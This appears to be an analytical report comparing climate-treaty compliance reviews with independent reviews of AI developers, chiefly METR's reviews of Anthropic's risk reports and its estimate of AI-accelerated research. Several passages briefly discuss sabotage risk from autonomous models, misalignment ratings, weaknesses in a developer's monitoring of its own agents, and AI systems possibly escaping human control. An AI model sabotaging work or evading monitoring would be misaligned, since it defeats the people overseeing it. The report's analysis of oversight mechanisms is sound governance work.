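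The branch did not punish a country in any of the twelve cases for emitting too much and being unable to cover the difference. Its record therefore provides almost no evidence that penalties can enforce a demanding target, though it is good evidence that they can improve countries' emissions accounts.

### Canada leaves

The facilitative branch did come across a country, Canada, that looked likely to emit far more than its target allowed. The target was 6 per cent below the base year, but Canada's emissions were on course to average 21 per cent above it. Canada told its reviewers that it did not plan to buy many units, and in November 2011 they recorded their "strong concern" that it could fail to comply.

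An excess of 27 per cent of base-year emissions in each of five years adds up to 1.35 years' worth of those emissions. The penalty would have deducted 1.3 times that amount, or about 1.75 years' worth, from Canada's next allowance, but it could only affect a country that accepted another target.

Canada gave notice that its withdrawal from the Protocol would take effect on 15 December 2012. In February 2012, the facilitative branch wrote to Canada to offer a dialogue and advice. Canada's climate ambassador understood this to be the branch's first early-warning case, but replied that Canada would no longer be a Party when compliance was assessed, so there was "little value in further engagement". The branch published the letters and closed the matter.

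UNFCCC reprints the correspondence, which also shows that Canada preferred its voluntary Copenhagen pledge. The ambassador stood by that pledge, which was to cut emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020, and wrote that measures in place or under way would deliver about a quarter of the reductions needed. Canada was willing to disclose a large shortfall against a target that carried no penalty.

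Defenders of gentle review can fairly cite Canada's withdrawal, because strict rules are of little use if the countries most likely to break them can leave. This does not prove that Canada left because of the penalty. A government that did not intend to meet its target might have left a weaker treaty too, and the Paris Agreement also allows withdrawal.

### What reviewers miss without their own measurements

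Kyoto's reviewers could visit countries, recalculate their emissions and refer compliance problems, but they seldom had independent data for checking a country's basic statistics. Philippe (2016) expected the Paris reviews to have the same weakness. *Bringing Information Credibility Back Into Transparency*, written a few months after the Paris conference, predicted that review panels would most likely conclude that the "data submitted are consistent with themselves".

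Consistency checks can find large errors, such as the one in Portugal's methane figure for oil refining. A visit can reveal that the office described in a report no longer does the work, as a visit to Athens did. But a wrong number can still be consistent with the rest of a report. For example, if a farm census misses half the cows, the reported emissions will still match the reported herd.

Comparing a report with another database may not help either. Carbon dioxide emissions are usually calculated from energy-use statistics, and Philippe points out that the large energy datasets of the United Nations, the International Energy Agency and the US government rely mainly on the same national statistics. Two databases can therefore agree because they copied the same mistake. Philippe gives the example of China. A month before the Paris conference, the New York Times reported that the country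 was burning much more coal than it had disclosed. A review that only checked whether coal tonnage had been correctly converted into carbon dioxide emissions would have missed the undisclosed coal.

Atmospheric measurements do not depend on government statistics, so they can provide an independent check on reported emissions. The simplest case is an industrial gas that has no natural source and hardly breaks down. Suppose the amount in the atmosphere rises by 10,000 tonnes in a year, while all countries together report emitting 4,000 tonnes. At least 6,000 tonnes are then missing from the reports.

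This does not reveal who released the gas. Researchers would need stations or satellites near the likely sources and a model of the winds to trace it back. The gap also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone filed a false figure, because some countries may file none for the gas. Carbon dioxide is even harder to trace, because plants, soils and oceans release and absorb huge amounts of it. In 2016, according to Philippe, independent data could not yet attribute emissions to a particular state well enough to check treaty compliance, though several advanced countries were working on it.

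It also matters who owns the instruments. In arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union each watched the other with its own satellites. That worked between two rivals with similar technology, but most Parties to a climate treaty have no satellites. A group such as the European Space Agency can share the cost among its members, but it still leaves other countries out. Philippe preferred a global network with open data, like the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban treaty, so that every government could check every other. The case for this is strong, because a small country accused by a large one would otherwise have to take the measurement on trust.

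A review of an AI developer has the same weakness if the reviewers see only the results of the developer's own tests. They can check whether the developer's conclusions follow from those results, but they won't see a dangerous ability that the tests missed. An outsider who can run new tests on the model is closer to a measuring station, because those tests could detect what the developer's did not.

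### Whether transparency makes countries do more

Supporters of the Paris system often call transparency the agreement's "backbone". Better figures are useful in themselves, but supporters also hope that governments will make better policy once they have the data, that voters and rival states will put pressure on laggards, and that countries will set tougher targets (more "ambitious" ones, in climate diplomacy) when they can see others acting.

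van Deursen and Gupta (2024), in *Is Enhanced Transparency the “Backbone” of the Paris Agreement?*, doubt much of this. The two researchers, from Wageningen University in the Netherlands, examined reports of 25 negotiating sessions between 2009 and 2015 and then the rules that came out of them. Besides noting that the new duties fell mainly on developing countries and left efforts hard to compare, they argued that reporting rules could limit governments' freedom to set their own targets. A ministry with few staff might, for instance, choose a target because it is easy to report on.

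They draw on a small group of critical studies. Aarti Gupta and Harro van Asselt argued in 2019 that more disclosure does not necessarily make states more accountable to one another. Romain Weikmans, van Asselt and Timmons Roberts thought the Paris requirements were unlikely to strengthen countries' targets. Another study found that training programmes for developing countries favour reporting on emissions cuts, which donors want, even where reporting on adaptation or finance may matter more to the countries themselves. These studies provide less independent support than their number suggests, because Gupta co-wrote two of them and the 2024 article, and van Asselt co-wrote two.

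The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky is more hopeful. According to van Deursen and Gupta, he considers the legal force of targets important but overrated, and argues that transparency, accountability and precision can also make a significant difference. There is some evidence that reporting and review improve what governments know. Greece built a better inventory system under pressure from reviewers, and many governments said that preparing their first Paris reports improved their coordination and tracking. However, the second set of gains is self-reported, and neither example shows that a government adopted a tougher target because of a review.

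The critics have the stronger argument about the rules. The limits on reviewers and the lack of comparable indicators partly block two of the obvious ways a report could lead to a tougher target. But this doesn't show that reporting has no effect. Outsiders can use the tables to make the judgements that reviewers are not allowed to make, as the World Resources Institute did for the largest economies. The 2024 article also appeared before most first reports were due, so it could assess the system's design but not its results.

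Neither side has a good way to isolate the effect of reporting and review. Nearly every government is supposed to report, which leaves no obvious comparison group, and governments change their targets for many other reasons, such as elections or cheaper solar panels. In 2023, researchers were still proposing a framework for tracing how reporting and review might change what states do. Canada is a discouraging example, since wide publicity about a 27-point gap did not keep it in the Protocol. But Canada gave notice of withdrawal within weeks of the reviewers' warning and may have decided to leave long before.

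A fairer test will take several years, because most governments whose reports have been reviewed received the results only in 2025 or 2026, and the second global stocktake runs until 2028.

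## Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports

The closest AI counterpart to a technical expert review is a series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In a risk report, a developer sets out the risks its models currently pose and the evidence for that judgement. METR's reviews have been fairly quick and sometimes blunt. In November 2026, less than three months after Anthropic published its August report, METR found that the company had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. But Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

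### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February and introduced risk reports and a section on their external review. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but pointed out that they still relied largely on self-reporting.

The same version dropped a stronger promise, to reduce the risks of Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, explains the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. The reports matter more as a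 result, because readers have fewer fixed promises to hold the company to.

Under version 3.4, a risk report should explain how the models' capabilities, the ways the models might cause a catastrophe and the safeguards fit together, and how high the overall risk is. It should also give Anthropic's reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic publishes the reports with some redactions and "aims" to have credible, independent outsiders review them.

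The wording is firmer for models that pass a threshold for automating research. Anthropic's plan for that stage includes a review by at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested external party". The company considers the threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
- AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects twice the earlier rate of progress, and that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

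Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms together normally improve training ninefold in a year, twice the rate would be 81-fold (nine times nine), not 18-fold. The baseline is the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. This definition is far more precise than anything in the Seoul commitments, but someone still has to choose a measure of progress and judge how much of any change is due to AI.

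Since April 2026 Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the company's board, request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review by the time of the August report.

### Who METR is

METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, and took its present name in December 2023. It is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It can afford to turn this money down because it has other funding. METR's *Updates* record funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

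AI companies give METR extensive free use of their models. METR also helped develop the idea behind safety frameworks, that a developer should strengthen its safeguards as its models' measured capabilities grow, so it may have some stake in showing that such frameworks can work. Its dependence on companies for access is more serious, because METR cannot inspect a company's internal data without permission, and a company that disliked a review could refuse to cooperate on the next one.

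### The first three reviews

METR's early reviews contain little sign that it held back to keep its access. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of taking actions on their own that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts and answered questions in writing and in interviews. Both the report and the review changed as a result.

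METR then reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and withheld five passages from the public version. METR found the evidence generally clear but suggested further analysis in places.

The third review, by METR (2026) in May, was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on an internal survey about the model's use. METR thought the survey showed very little, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at answering such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone,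 and that it agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR therefore used its own measurements to check a conclusion, which climate reviewers can seldom do. Anthropic also planned changes to the February report, whereas Portugal's reviewers could only ask for corrections in the country's next report. However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, and that METR had not considered whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

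One of METR's objections in May, which turned out to be important, was that Anthropic had focused its argument on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

### The August report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. The 186-page report covers the models the company had on 15 July. According to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated none of the four kinds of risk above "low". It raised its rating for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic was less confident than before about automated research because its models had reached the top of its best tests, which could no longer measure improvement.

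The report was candid in places. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the automated filters that guard against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It also revealed that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code in its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

The trouble was with one phrase in the public version, where Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's own threshold uses the same factor, so the company was in effect saying that it had not reached the threshold.

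Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR put the speed-up at 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought it would have been more informative to call this roughly two than less than two.

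Although 1.97 is less than two, the public phrase suggested a safe margin below the threshold. The private text described a number so close to the threshold that Anthropic could not tell whether it was above or below.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

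### How METR got to "about twice as fast"

METR could read the private report because it was also carrying out a much larger study at Anthropic. It assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the study from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

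The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to AP (2026), it showed that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion was narrower and more tentative. Most of the project's staff judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

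The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many tests into one score. Anthropic uses its own version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| How METR calculated it | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
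| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration. METR said the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress was understated or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

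The index therefore does not establish a doubling by itself. METR also relied on other internal evidence, most of which the public cannot see.

The access made a difference even to the index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that much harder to believe. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a METR researcher, had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so METR was probably not looking for a dramatic result.

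The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power. It thought that factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. One Anthropic researcher said they could try far more ideas now that each no longer took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, though writing an experiment faster does not help much if it then waits a week for a training run. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

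Unlike in May, METR had no measurements of its own to compare with Anthropic's. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so its estimate depends on scores that the company supplied. In this respect METR, though very well informed, was in the same position as a climate team working from a government's energy statistics.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

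Anthropic said it redacted the information because it "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious argument, because if fast progress is the danger, publishing ways to speed it up would make the danger worse. But a company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material needed protection. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them on both safety and commercial grounds and agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

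METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers can see that a competent outsider, unpaid by Anthropic, examined the evidence and reached a view, but they can't check whether the hidden evidence supports a factor of two more strongly than a factor of 1.3. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them acceptable for the sake of the study, and urged Congress to subpoena the full version.

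### The statement of 10 November

Five days after METR published its two documents, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because its wording, "observe or expect", includes forecasts.

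The timing is consistent with METR having influenced the change, but doesn't prove it. Before the filing, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not on the project, had publicly concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic would have found it awkward to tell investors the same week that it had not.

The statement has other good explanations. Anthropic had put its estimate just below two in August, and three more months of progress might have closed the gap. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already named AI's role in building its successors as a leading concern. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose anything that might matter to investors. Without knowing when Anthropic decided to make the statement, outsiders cannot tell whether the review caused it, hastened it or made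 no difference.

METR can claim more credit for the August wording, because only someone who had read both versions could see how far the public phrase differed from the private estimate. METR compared them and published what it found. The miscounted survey answer is a similar but smaller case.

Anthropic also conceded less in its statement than METR had suggested. METR thought that the July models might already have crossed the threshold, while Anthropic based its decision on models still to come. Two people with identical data could disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would have made it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Whether that counts as a doubling depends on how one reads the baseline in the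 policy.

### Reviews at other developers

Anthropic's arrangement is the most developed, but METR has also worked with other developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR stated that none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Such reports therefore need not be heavily redacted, though answering a question about how fast a company is progressing probably involves more trade secrets.

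In October 2025 METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and described how OpenAI had responded to them. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026. In October 2026 METR reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

Anthropic is bringing in more reviewers too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It also mentions early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's two reviews of the August report did not cover its sections on chemical and biological weapons.

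### METR beside a climate review team

The two kinds of review differ on almost every point that matters to someone relying on them:

| | Climate review | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The report, plus officials' answers and extra data | From the risk report alone to extensive internal data and interviews |
| Who chooses the reviewers | The UN secretariat, from experts whom governments nominate | Anthropic, subject to the Trust's approval |
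| Power to judge substance | May not judge whether a target or policy is adequate | May reject the company's conclusions about risk |
| Right of reply | Comments on a draft, with the country's explanation printed beside each finding | Comments before publication |
| Secrecy | The findings are public | Anthropic may redact non-public information |
| Coverage | Every Party that files a report | Companies that agree to take part |

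METR has had much more access than the Paris Agreement's expert reviewers. It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, or about 27 working weeks of staff time, on a single question. Nine experts spent one week in Lisbon on Portugal's entire report, not counting preparation and drafting. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

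Such terms are new and depend on the company's goodwill. That same month, METR published a review of part of the August report under the old terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had only the internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. Governments have no such veto over climate reviews.

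METR can also reach the kind of conclusion that the Paris rules forbid. It wrote in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and in November that the company might already have crossed its own threshold. Under the Paris rules, Ghana's reviewers could not use the country's own forecast to judge whether it would meet its target.

But METR has much less to judge against. Portugal's reviewers could check the country's methane figure with a standard factor, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that AI is ready for "verifying" and "auditing" at all. Cotra argues that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Good scores may only show that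 training taught a model to do well on the tests. If so, a review is largely expert judgement, and other experts need to see the evidence to challenge that judgement. Secrecy therefore does more harm here than in climate reporting, where a country can mark the output of its only factory as confidential without hiding most of its inventory.

Deep access also creates security risks, because each additional reviewer with access to a company's systems is another possible target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. It believes that the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

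METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research after 12 weeks, while Portugal waited 18 months for its climate review. But AI also changes faster than a national energy system. METR's review came out nearly four months after the date the August report covered, and at METR's estimated rate, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about seven and a half months.

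Outside review of AI developers is weakest in its coverage. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies it has worked with on pilot risk assessments. These are five of the twenty Seoul signatories, counting DeepMind as part of Google. Taking part in a pilot also involves much less than submitting every risk report to outside review. Some of the other signatories may use different reviewers, but none promised in Seoul to have one. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in 2026, may extend outside review to more companies. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to partner with independent auditors or evaluators, which would not commit signatories to publishing the findings.

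## Questions from other governments and the follow-up of missing reports

Countries also have to answer public questions from other governments, which neither the Hiroshima questionnaire nor METR's reviews require of AI developers. In June 2026, 37 countries answered such questions, and the official summary drew no conclusions about any of them. When a country fails to report, a compliance committee writes to it. The number of countries missing a mandatory report fell from 37 in April 2025 to 14 in July 2026, but the letters probably caused only part of the fall. Twelve countries with an overdue report or target had never replied to the committee.

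### How a round of questions works

Peer questioning consists of a written round and then a session in person. For the June 2026 session, the timetable was:

| Step | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Governments can start sending written questions | 8 March |
| Last day for questions that call for an answer | 8 April |
| Written answers due | 8 May |
| Written answers due from developing countries using flexibility | 25 May |
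| Statements and spoken questions in Bonn | 10, 12 and 13 June |
| Date of the official summary | 2 July |

Governments may ask how a country is carrying out its NDC and what it is doing about climate finance. The country must make its "best efforts" to answer questions that arrive on time, but it may ignore late ones. It may also reply that a question is out of scope. UNFCCC's *Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement* (2026), which sets out the practical arrangements for the next session, does not provide for anyone to overrule such an objection. A country would probably raise this objection if asked whether its target is high enough, since the scope covers progress towards the target, not the choice of target.

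Each country also records a video presentation, which the secretariat posts online and screens at the conference. A delegate then makes a statement in person, lasting up to five minutes. After four or five statements, other delegates question that group of countries together. Each group has about 90 minutes for statements and questions combined. The chair encourages delegates to ask no more than two questions at a time and to leave technical details for the written round.

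Campaigners have long complained that only governments may ask questions. At the 2018 climate conference in Katowice, *F. M. C. P*, an article in the Climate Action Network's newsletter ECO, thanked the Marshall Islands for putting the newsletter's questions to Germany in an earlier version of the process. It also asked governments to let campaigners ask such questions themselves. They still can't, so outsiders need a government willing to ask for them.

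### The session of June 2026

The 37 countries received 182 written questions, an average of about five each, though Bhutan, Latvia, Lithuania and Uruguay received none, according to UNFCCC's *Procedural summary report on the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress* (2026). All the questions came from Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. All seven are rich. Writing a good question requires reading a long technical report, and a small climate ministry may have nobody to spare for that.

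More governments asked questions in person, with 24 Parties asking 148 in total. They included Belize, the Cook Islands, Gambia, Malawi and Samoa, though eight of the 24 were the EU or its member states. China, Brazil and Indonesia answered questions but asked none, and India neither asked nor answered any.

About half of the spoken questions concerned NDCs and policies to cut emissions, according to UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). Roughly another fifth were about the laws and institutions behind the reports. A government that asks such a question may simply want advice for its own next report. That is a good use of the session, but it puts little pressure on the country answering.

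The timetable in UNFCCC's *Third working group session of the Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress (FMCP3)* allowed four three-hour meetings, which left less than 20 minutes per country, including its statement. As a result, 42 of the 148 spoken questions went unanswered in the room. The chair invited the 22 countries concerned to reply in writing, and the session's web page now has follow-up responses from 21 countries. Most of the 42 questions therefore probably received some kind of answer, but nobody could challenge the written replies in the room.

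The format also lets governments choose what to talk about first. The chair's letter for the following session described the process as a chance to "understand and commend" countries' progress. In June Chris Bowen, Australia's climate minister, talked about the spread of rooftop solar and said the country was installing 1,200 household batteries a day. Other governments can raise less flattering subjects, but only in the few minutes that remain.

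In Ghana's case, the questions also came too early. Ghana appeared on 13 June, more than two weeks before its expert reviewers sent it their draft report and twelve weeks before the final report came out. Other governments therefore could not use the report's 77 findings with recommendations or its table of policy savings, which has odd figures for 2022 and 2030. Yet the official closing the session congratulated all 37 countries on completing the full cycle of "reporting, review and multilateral consideration of progress".

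The official summary lists who represented each country, who asked questions and how many they asked. It does not assess whether any country is on track or how good its answers were. The secretariat publishes the questions and answers along with recordings of the session, so a journalist could find out whether a government dodged a question, but would have to go through the papers for 37 countries and about 12 hours of video.

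C2ES (2026) defends peer questioning as "non-punitive and non-intrusive by design" but mandatory for everyone, and regrets that people routinely treat transparency as a niche technical exercise. Both points are fair. China and the United Kingdom have to answer questions about their climate policies under the same rules, which is unusual. But only seven Parties sent written questions, so most governments do not yet seem to think the exercise is worth much preparation.

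Delegates also held informal dialogues, with 14 rounds of five-minute conversations. They may well speak more frankly there than in the formal session.

### The November session and the queue behind it

The June session was the third. The first, in June 2025, covered three countries, and the second, in Belém that November, covered nine. UNFCCC (2025) counted 46 Parties taking part in the second, far more than the nine answering questions.

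Another 37 countries were due to answer questions in the same format at COP31 in Antalya in November 2026. According to the draft cover decision that UNFCCC published on 19 November, 80 countries had gone through peer questioning, 31 more than before the conference, so some of the 37 may have postponed, as several countries had done a year earlier for logistical reasons. The draft also listed 112 expert reviews, up from 84 in July.

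If the figure of 80 is right, 114 of the 194 Parties have yet to answer questions about their first reports. Questions about the second reports are due to start at the end of 2027, and there is time for only one regular session before then. At 37 countries a session, the secretariat would need more than three sessions to finish the first round. Small island states and the least developed countries may take part as a group, so it could combine some of them. Otherwise it would have to hold longer sessions, give each country even less time, or let the two rounds overlap.

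If a country's report is more than a year late, the secretariat still arranges, in consultation with its government, for the country to take part in peer questioning. This is one of the better rules in the system, because without it a government with something to hide could escape both the review and the questions by never filing a report.

### Letters to countries that do not report

The compliance committee has twelve members, each with an alternate, from the UN's regional groups, the small island states and the least developed countries. C2ES lists four ways in which it can take up a case:

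- A country asks for help with its own compliance.
- A country fails to submit an NDC, a transparency report or, if it is a developed country, its advance information on climate finance, or does not take part in peer questioning.
- Expert reviews reveal "significant and persistent inconsistencies" between a country's reports and the reporting rules.
- Many countries have the same problem.

The committee has so far dealt almost entirely with missing documents. It opened 208 cases in 2025, 171 about new NDCs, which had been due that February, and 37 about transparency reports, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) shows that 30 of the 37 countries had not filed an emissions inventory and 33 had not filed the information needed to track their NDC. Two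 developed countries had not reported the support they gave to others.

The committee updated its counts at each meeting. The figures for 2026 come from UNFCCC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026) and UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026):

| Number of countries | April 2025 | July 2025 | October 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a mandatory report | 37 | 33 | 28 | 15 | 14 |
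| Without a new NDC | 171 | 163 | 130 | 55 | 45 |
| Filed a report without being obliged to | 14 | 16 | 17 | 26 | 28 |

The bottom row covers the small island states and the least developed countries. By July 2026, 105 of the 119 countries required to file (88 per cent) had done so in full. Of the 75 countries not required to file, 28 (37 per cent) had filed.

The committee starts by writing to a country's official contact person for the climate treaty. It gave countries until 22 September 2025 to respond to its first letters and said it had no power to move the original deadlines. Countries that replied mostly explained the delay and said when they expected to file. The committee followed up with reminders and individual letters, some of them to governments that had missed their own new dates.

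The committee can also hold a consultation, which takes place online because there is no money for travel. Officials explain their difficulties to the committee, and staff from the bodies that provide money and training may join the call. Four countries had consultations in autumn 2025, and all gave dates for finishing their work. One had submitted its NDC by the following March, but the committee was still following up with the other three in July. A fifth country requested a consultation but never confirmed that it would take part.

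Some countries said they had not reported because their funding arrived late, they had no working inventory system or they were waiting for internal approval. Others cited political instability or armed conflict. The committee has since produced a guide to the help available. The guide is useful to ministries that have trouble finding a consultant, but it does little for countries at war.

### How much credit the committee deserves

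At the March 2026 meeting, Christine Adam, the secretariat's chief legal adviser, credited the committee with driving the resolution of 50 cases in 2025. That is the number closed between the April and October meetings, 41 for NDCs and nine for transparency reports. But a case closes when the country files, whatever its reason, so the count doesn't show how many filings the committee prompted.

Many of the late reports would have arrived anyway. Eleven countries filed between the deadline of 31 December 2024 and the April meeting, before the committee had opened any cases. Only four more filed in the three and a half months after that meeting. There is no sign of a rush after the letters went out, but the letters may still have helped, since the countries that were nearly ready would have filed first.

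The biggest drop came between October 2025 and March 2026, when 13 more countries filed their mandatory reports and 75 submitted NDCs. The 2025 climate conference in Belém took place in that period, and governments like to have something to announce at these conferences. Late funding may also have arrived by then.

The countries without a duty to file offer a rough comparison, because the committee did not open cases over their missing reports. In April 2025, 61 of these countries had not yet filed. By July 2026, 14 of them (23 per cent) had done so, which doubled the group's filings from 14 to 28. Of the 37 countries the committee was following up with, 23 (62 per cent) filed over the same 15 months. This large difference is some evidence that a legal duty backed by reminders helps, but the two groups differ in too many other ways for it to be strong evidence. The countries without the duty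 tend to be poorer or smaller, and they never had a deadline.

The letters may have had only a small effect, but they took little work to send. The OECD could send similar letters to organisations that stop answering the Hiroshima questionnaire. It would need only a list of due dates and someone to write the letters.

### Twelve countries that never replied

More than 45 governments had sent the committee no information by October 2025, and 28 still had sent none by March 2026. In July, twelve countries with an overdue NDC or transparency report had not answered any of its letters.

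In March the committee discussed naming the silent countries in the report of its July meeting, but members disagreed and postponed the decision. They disagreed again in July, and decided to invite the twelve countries to a consultation in September. Depending on how the countries responded, the committee would then discuss whether to name them in its annual report to governments. The September meeting was scheduled for the 1st to the 4th, and its agenda, UNFCCC's *Provisional agenda and annotations* (2026), included the annual report.

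The committee discusses individual countries in private, so outsiders can't tell which members objected to naming them, or why. A member might reasonably argue that a government in a civil war does not deserve a public rebuke for a late inventory, though by July the committee had been asking for more than a year. Even a two-line reply explaining the situation would have taken a country off the list.

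Officially naming the missing countries would reveal less than the long dispute over it suggests, because NDCs and transparency reports are public and anyone can check the secretariat's lists to see which countries are missing. Journalists already do this. Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) reported that Oman had published its NDC soon after the July meeting, which reduced the number missing from 45 to 44. Outsiders cannot see which governments failed to answer the letters, which would be useful for distinguishing governments that are struggling from those that may not be trying.

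The disagreement matters for any AI scheme that relies on reputation. The compliance committee has clear evidence, a public deadline and a duty that each country accepted by joining the agreement, but it still could not agree in two meetings to publish twelve names. A body made up of AI companies, or of governments that want to attract them, would probably find it no easier. It would be simpler to decide in advance that the names of late filers will be published automatically after a fixed number of months.

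### Why review findings have had so little consequence

The committee can also follow up on the quality of reports, but its power to do so is much weaker. If a report has "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting rules, the committee may take up the matter only "with the consent of the Party concerned". It must then base its discussion on the expert review's recommendations and any written comments the country made during the review.

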